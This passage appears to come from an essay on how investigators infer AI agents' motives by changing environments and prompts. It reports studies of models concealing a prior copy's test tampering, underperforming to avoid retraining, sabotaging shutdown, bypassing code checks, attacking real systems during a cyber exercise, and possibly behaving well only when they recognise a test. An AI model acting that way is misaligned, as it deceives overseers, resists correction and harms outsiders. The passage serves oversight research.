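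Wijk and colleagues had to use messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what the agents knew, and their conclusion depends on that reconstruction. If the agents had not already been able to produce flags, taking the same five datasets would have been much stronger evidence that they were looking for answers. The agents could also have submitted the flag straight away, and only their belief about the scorer explains why they didn't. An auditor with only a list of the files taken would have seen agents stealing solutions, with no sign that they could already produce the flags.

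## Which further tests separate rival explanations?

An auditor who can only read logs is limited to the situations the agent encountered. Rerunning the agent lets the auditor change the situation, and two explanations that fit the same log may predict different behaviour after the change.

### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an observer can't identify an agent's reward. Some rewards differ only in scale or by a constant, which is harmless, and no experiment can tell them apart. Other rewards happen to produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose what each action leads to can tell this second kind apart with a small number of experiments.

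For example, the coding agent that reads the specification before repairing a program behaved identically under two rewards, one giving 10 for a proper repair and the other giving 9 for reading. A guess was worth 4 and the discount factor was 0.9. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes the environment.

| Environment | Agent that values the repair | Agent that values reading |
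|---|---|---|
| Original | Reads (9 against 4) | Reads (9 against 4) |
| Session ends once the agent has read | Guesses (0 against 4) | Reads (9 against 4) |
| Original, with a discount factor of 0.3 | Guesses (3 against 4) | Reads (9 against 4) |

The experimenter could produce the last row by giving the session a 70% chance of ending before each new step and telling the agent so. Cao and colleagues' result about a second environment, which assumes perfect knowledge of the agent's policy, also holds for a second discount factor.

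*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a procedure simple enough to follow by hand. The agent can stay in a state or leave for another whose reward is fixed at zero. The observer adds a penalty or bonus for staying and watches whether the agent stays. Suppose the agent's own reward for the state is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

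1. With no charge, the agent stays, so the reward is at least 0.
2. With a charge of 0.5, it leaves, so the reward is at most 0.5.
3. With a charge of 0.25, it stays, so the reward is at least 0.25.
4. With a charge of 0.375, it leaves, so the reward is at most 0.375.

Each choice halves the range, and seven are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.01. The observer can do this for every state at once, so a larger problem doesn't need more tasks.

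The procedure assumes that the agent never makes mistakes. If the agent had left by accident in the first task, the observer would have concluded that its reward was at most 0, and no later task would have corrected the error. Repeating each task protects against occasional slips but not against a consistent bias. The procedure also assumes that the agent's own reward stays the same while the observer changes the task. No experiment can rule out the possibility that the agent values everything equally.

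Most observers can't design environments freely, but some can choose from a fixed list. Amin and Singh show that repeatedly picking the most informative environment on the list is close to the best possible strategy. If someone else sets the tasks, the tasks may be so alike that the reward never becomes clear. Even then, Amin and colleagues prove that an assistant acting on a person's behalf will make only a limited number of serious mistakes, because it learns something about what the person wants from each one.

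An observer can also intervene while the agent is acting, which researchers call active goal recognition. In the airport example, a barrier at the entrance made every passenger turn immediately. A guard could have the same effect on one passenger by stepping in front of them as they walk up the middle of the hall. This works only while the passenger's response would depend on their destination, so the guard learns nothing by blocking someone who has already turned left. A passenger who realises why the guard moved may start to hide their destination, and none of the proofs above cover an agent that reacts to being tested.

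### Changing what a language model reads

Language models fit these assumptions poorly. They make mistakes, and they take many of their aims from the prompt, which experimenters often want to change. Researchers have still begun to use such changes to find out why a model did something suspicious, in a field they call model forensics. *Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a method of reading the model's written reasoning for hypotheses about its motive, then changing the prompt or the environment to test them.

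The second step can make the same choice much more informative. Suppose the coding agent has opened the grading script. The observer weighs the same three goals as in the first example, but thinks an agent trying to fix the bug would open the script 30% of the time to check the output format. The probability that the agent wants to pass the grader by any means is then about 10%. If the observer reruns the agent and it opens the script again, this probability rises to only 18%. But if the observer adds the output format to the instructions before the rerun, an agent trying to fix the bug would open the script just 5% of the time. Opening it again would then raise the probability to 46%, with 30% for fixing the bug and 24% for reading everything. If the agent doesn't open the script, the probability falls below 5%.

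*Model Incrimination* tries the method in six environments in which models behave in concerning ways. One finding is that the model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts to save effort. It had to add a check to some code but sometimes bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors it found. If the model was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. When the researchers asked it what to do in such a case, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task. They found no sign that it tried to hide the shortcut, but caution that this doesn't establish that the model thought the shortcut was acceptable.

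### A deception with one main cause

Aditya and Gerson asked models to take a maths test and then report anything suspicious about it. During the test, each model found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy explained that it had made the questions too easy to prevent the test from being used to assess models for deployment in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, DeepSeek R1 said it had seen nothing suspicious.

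R1 might have interpreted the question as excluding the note. To check, the researchers changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only one of 86 runs, so it evidently interpreted the question as including the note.

In its reasoning, R1 often cited its identity with the earlier copy, writing in one run that "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions". The researchers therefore ran a version in which an employee with the same objection to weapons had tampered with the test instead. R1's rate of deception fell to 7.4%, while the rates for other models fell by half at most. If R1 had deceived mainly because it objected to weapons, changing who tampered with the test should have made little difference. R1 also expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is evidence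 against the explanation that it trusted its own notes more.

This is strong evidence that the earlier copy's involvement mattered to R1, but weaker evidence that R1 wanted to be consistent. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy as R1 was writing its reasoning, deception fell only to 33.0%, a drop about a third as large as the one they got by changing who had tampered. The earlier copy may have influenced R1 in ways R1 didn't write down. Or R1 may have had a separate reason to report the employee, such as thinking that an employer should know when its staff sabotage a test.

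### A disclosure with several causes

In another of their environments, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, it found a legal review revealing that the company's main client in Myanmar was using its product to watch an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the review contained nothing troubling.

| Change to the files or prompt | Runs with a warning |
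|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client watches vehicles, not people | 35% |
| No mention that the model is working unsupervised | 51% |
| The review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says the business is lawful | 56% |
| The client is in Sweden, not Myanmar | 59% |
| Several changes together | About 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect, but no single change came close to stopping the warnings. Some causes had a clear effect only after others were removed. Moving the client to Sweden made little difference by itself, but it lowered the warning rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons to object, including signs that the company was misrepresenting its business. An observer who changed one thing at a time would have missed this effect.

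How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, but a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and its landlords in 11%. A model whose only goal was to stop the surveillance would presumably have warned the regulator or the reporter most often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was partly trying to protect people with money at stake.

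The model's own explanations varied with how it was asked. When asked to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time, legal duties 97% of the time and ethics 84%. When asked to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. The experiments give much stronger evidence for a list of influences on this model's behaviour than for any single objective.

### Designing a fair test

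The same researchers explain how to set up such investigations in a post from March 2026. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, give five criteria:

1. The behaviour has several plausible explanations, or none that is obvious.
2. It isn't what one would expect from the model's training.
3. The instructions have one clear meaning.
4. Nothing in the environment suggests the bad behaviour to the model.
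5. The situation could plausibly occur in real life.

A case that looked like self-preservation illustrates the third criterion. Before an arithmetic test, DeepSeek R1 read a document saying that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed by further training. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a line from the prompt about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

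Gerson and Aditya removed that line and moved the consequences to a note at the end of a longer document. The note said that the policy still applied but that models wouldn't see it during the test. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, about the rate expected from honest mistakes. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

They conclude that confusion fully explains the behaviour of both models. The result supports this for R1, whose reasoning also pointed to confusion. But the new version also made the threat much easier to overlook, so a model that cared about being deployed might have scored well because it paid less attention to the threat. The evidence for o3 is weaker still, because outsiders can't read its full reasoning.

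R1's concealment of the tampering is also open to question by their fourth criterion. The earlier copy said in its note that it had reported nothing, which gave R1 both an excuse for deception and an example of it. This may have raised the 46.9% rate. It matters less for the comparison with the employee, as long as both versions of the note offered the same excuse and example.

### The dispute over shutdown

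Unclear instructions are also central to a dispute about whether language models resist being turned off. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their computer. Across more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged the shutdown, in some cases even when told to allow it. Gerson and Aditya list three possible reasons: a drive to survive, unclear instructions, and a learned habit of finishing tasks no matter what.

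A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, varying the instructions and running each version 1,000 times. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| That it might be shut down and must allow this | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
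| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. The DeepMind team concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction mattered more. Gemini's reasoning fits this conclusion, since it raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle in 89% of the runs where the model failed to comply despite the warning.

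The 7% in the first row overstates the resistance, because a model that paused to save its work counted as failing to comply. The clearest instructions set priorities but also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped in a mistaken attempt to accept the shutdown. That added instruction could account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

While the DeepMind team was writing up these results, Palisade published follow-up experiments in which clearer instructions made resistance less common but did not eliminate it. Palisade's wording worked less well than the DeepMind team's when the team tried it in its own environment, so differences in wording explain some of the disagreement.

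Both sides' experiments show that models sometimes interfere with a shutdown, that wording has a large effect, and that clearer instructions increase compliance. The DeepMind team accepts that the results are consistent with a mild preference for survival. A model with such a preference might still obey a clear order, just as an employee who hates early meetings may attend one when told to. Clarifying the instructions can therefore rule out a strong drive to survive in this setting, but not a weak one.

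The remaining disagreement is over what to worry about. In the online discussion of the DeepMind results, critics argued that a model can be dangerous without a survival drive, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. A defender replied that better instructions can control a motive that comes from the instructions, and that a goal the model carries from one task to the next would be much more worrying. This reply depends on models continuing to obey clear instructions that get in the way of a task.

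### Did the models think their targets were fake?

Later in 2026, investigators tested whether a false belief could explain a more serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 had been told during a cybersecurity exercise that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic, which makes the model, first said that Mythos 5 seemed to have thought it was attacking a simulation, because it had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. The company later said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written.

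If the false belief explained the attack, evidence that the systems were real should have made Mythos 5 less likely to go ahead. Anthropic tested this by adding such evidence and rerunning the model from two points in the original log. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as it had without the evidence.

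Only a plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. When Anthropic added a line describing the target as a "live host on the public internet", the model never used that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model may stop when it is certain of doing harm but not when harm is only likely. The position of the line may also have mattered. In a separate test, a reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but 40% when it came three turns earlier.

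The same tests gave different results for two other Claude models that had attacked real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it, and the model was much less likely to continue when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, but it stopped every time if Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. An investigator with only the three intrusion logs might have looked for a single explanation.

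*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

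Those three runs are relevant to the shutdown dispute because they show a model sometimes disregarding a clear instruction that interfered with its task. However, the instruction appeared in the model's own summary, and it might have had more effect in a message from the user.

If a model attacks but answers correctly when asked whether the person involved is real, a false belief is a poor explanation for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the person was real, and all 15 were arguments that the person was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

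Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell whether they are better behaved or better at recognising tests. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes testing the effect of such awareness by telling the agents in that incident that OpenAI staff would be watching closely and seeing whether they behave differently.

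### Do interpretability tools help?

All of these investigations relied mainly on what the models wrote and did. So far, comparisons give little sign that tools for examining a model's internal activity reveal more. In CHIVE, a study from August 2026, readers tried to predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Those with interpretability tools did no better than those with only the transcript.

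AuditBench compared tools by giving them to an AI investigator, which searched for hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into language models. Tools that looked inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs. The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

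The ranking of tools in AuditBench may not hold for a goal that nobody planted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its internal activity that simple tools can detect. Interpretability tools could therefore look better on test models like AuditBench's than on a model that acquired a goal during ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise report that how easily such test models can be interpreted depends strongly on how they were trained.

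Anthropic used two interpretability tools on Mythos 5 and found hints that the model's internal activity conflicted with its written claims that the environment was simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions where its text made this claim, one tool described the model's internal activity as indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because that tool can produce false descriptions.

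### Does changing the situation change the motive?

These tests may not reveal why an agent acted as it did in the original run, because an edited prompt may give it a new motive. For example, putting the output format in the coding agent's instructions removes an honest reason to open the grading script, but it also draws attention to how the work will be graded, which might tempt an agent that had not thought of cheating. Aditya and Gerson consider this the main difficulty with their most effective method, and ask how an investigator can know what an edit really changed.

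They partly answer this by checking the edit itself. When they changed the surveillance in the investor email from people to vehicles, they also had Kimi K2.5 explain its actions. It stopped mentioning human rights, and its mentions of ethics fell from 84% to 26%. The edit worked as intended but did not remove every ethical concern, so the fall in warnings from 65% to 35% may understate how much ethics mattered.

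Another safeguard is to make several edits that share little except the feature under test. R1 was also more willing to cover for an earlier copy than for an employee when the reason for tampering was surveillance or a model's planned retirement. An accidental effect of the wording about weapons could not explain all of these results. *Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of proof because there is no record of a model's true motive to check against.

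Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, make the comparison more precise by holding the model's response fixed. They measure how editing the prompt changes the probability the model gives to each word of that response, then look for the parts of the network that produce the change. This removes random differences between responses, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a new motive would change those probabilities too.

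The objection is strongest when someone is assigning blame for a particular act. Someone deciding whether to keep using an agent needs to know how it will behave in many situations, so it helps to know that a motive depends on a sentence in the prompt. The observer can describe the objective together with its conditions, for example that R1 conceals tampering by a copy of itself but usually reports the same tampering by an employee.

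This doesn't help if the edit makes the agent realise that someone is testing it. An agent that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass every version it recognised as a test, so the observer would learn only how it behaves under observation.
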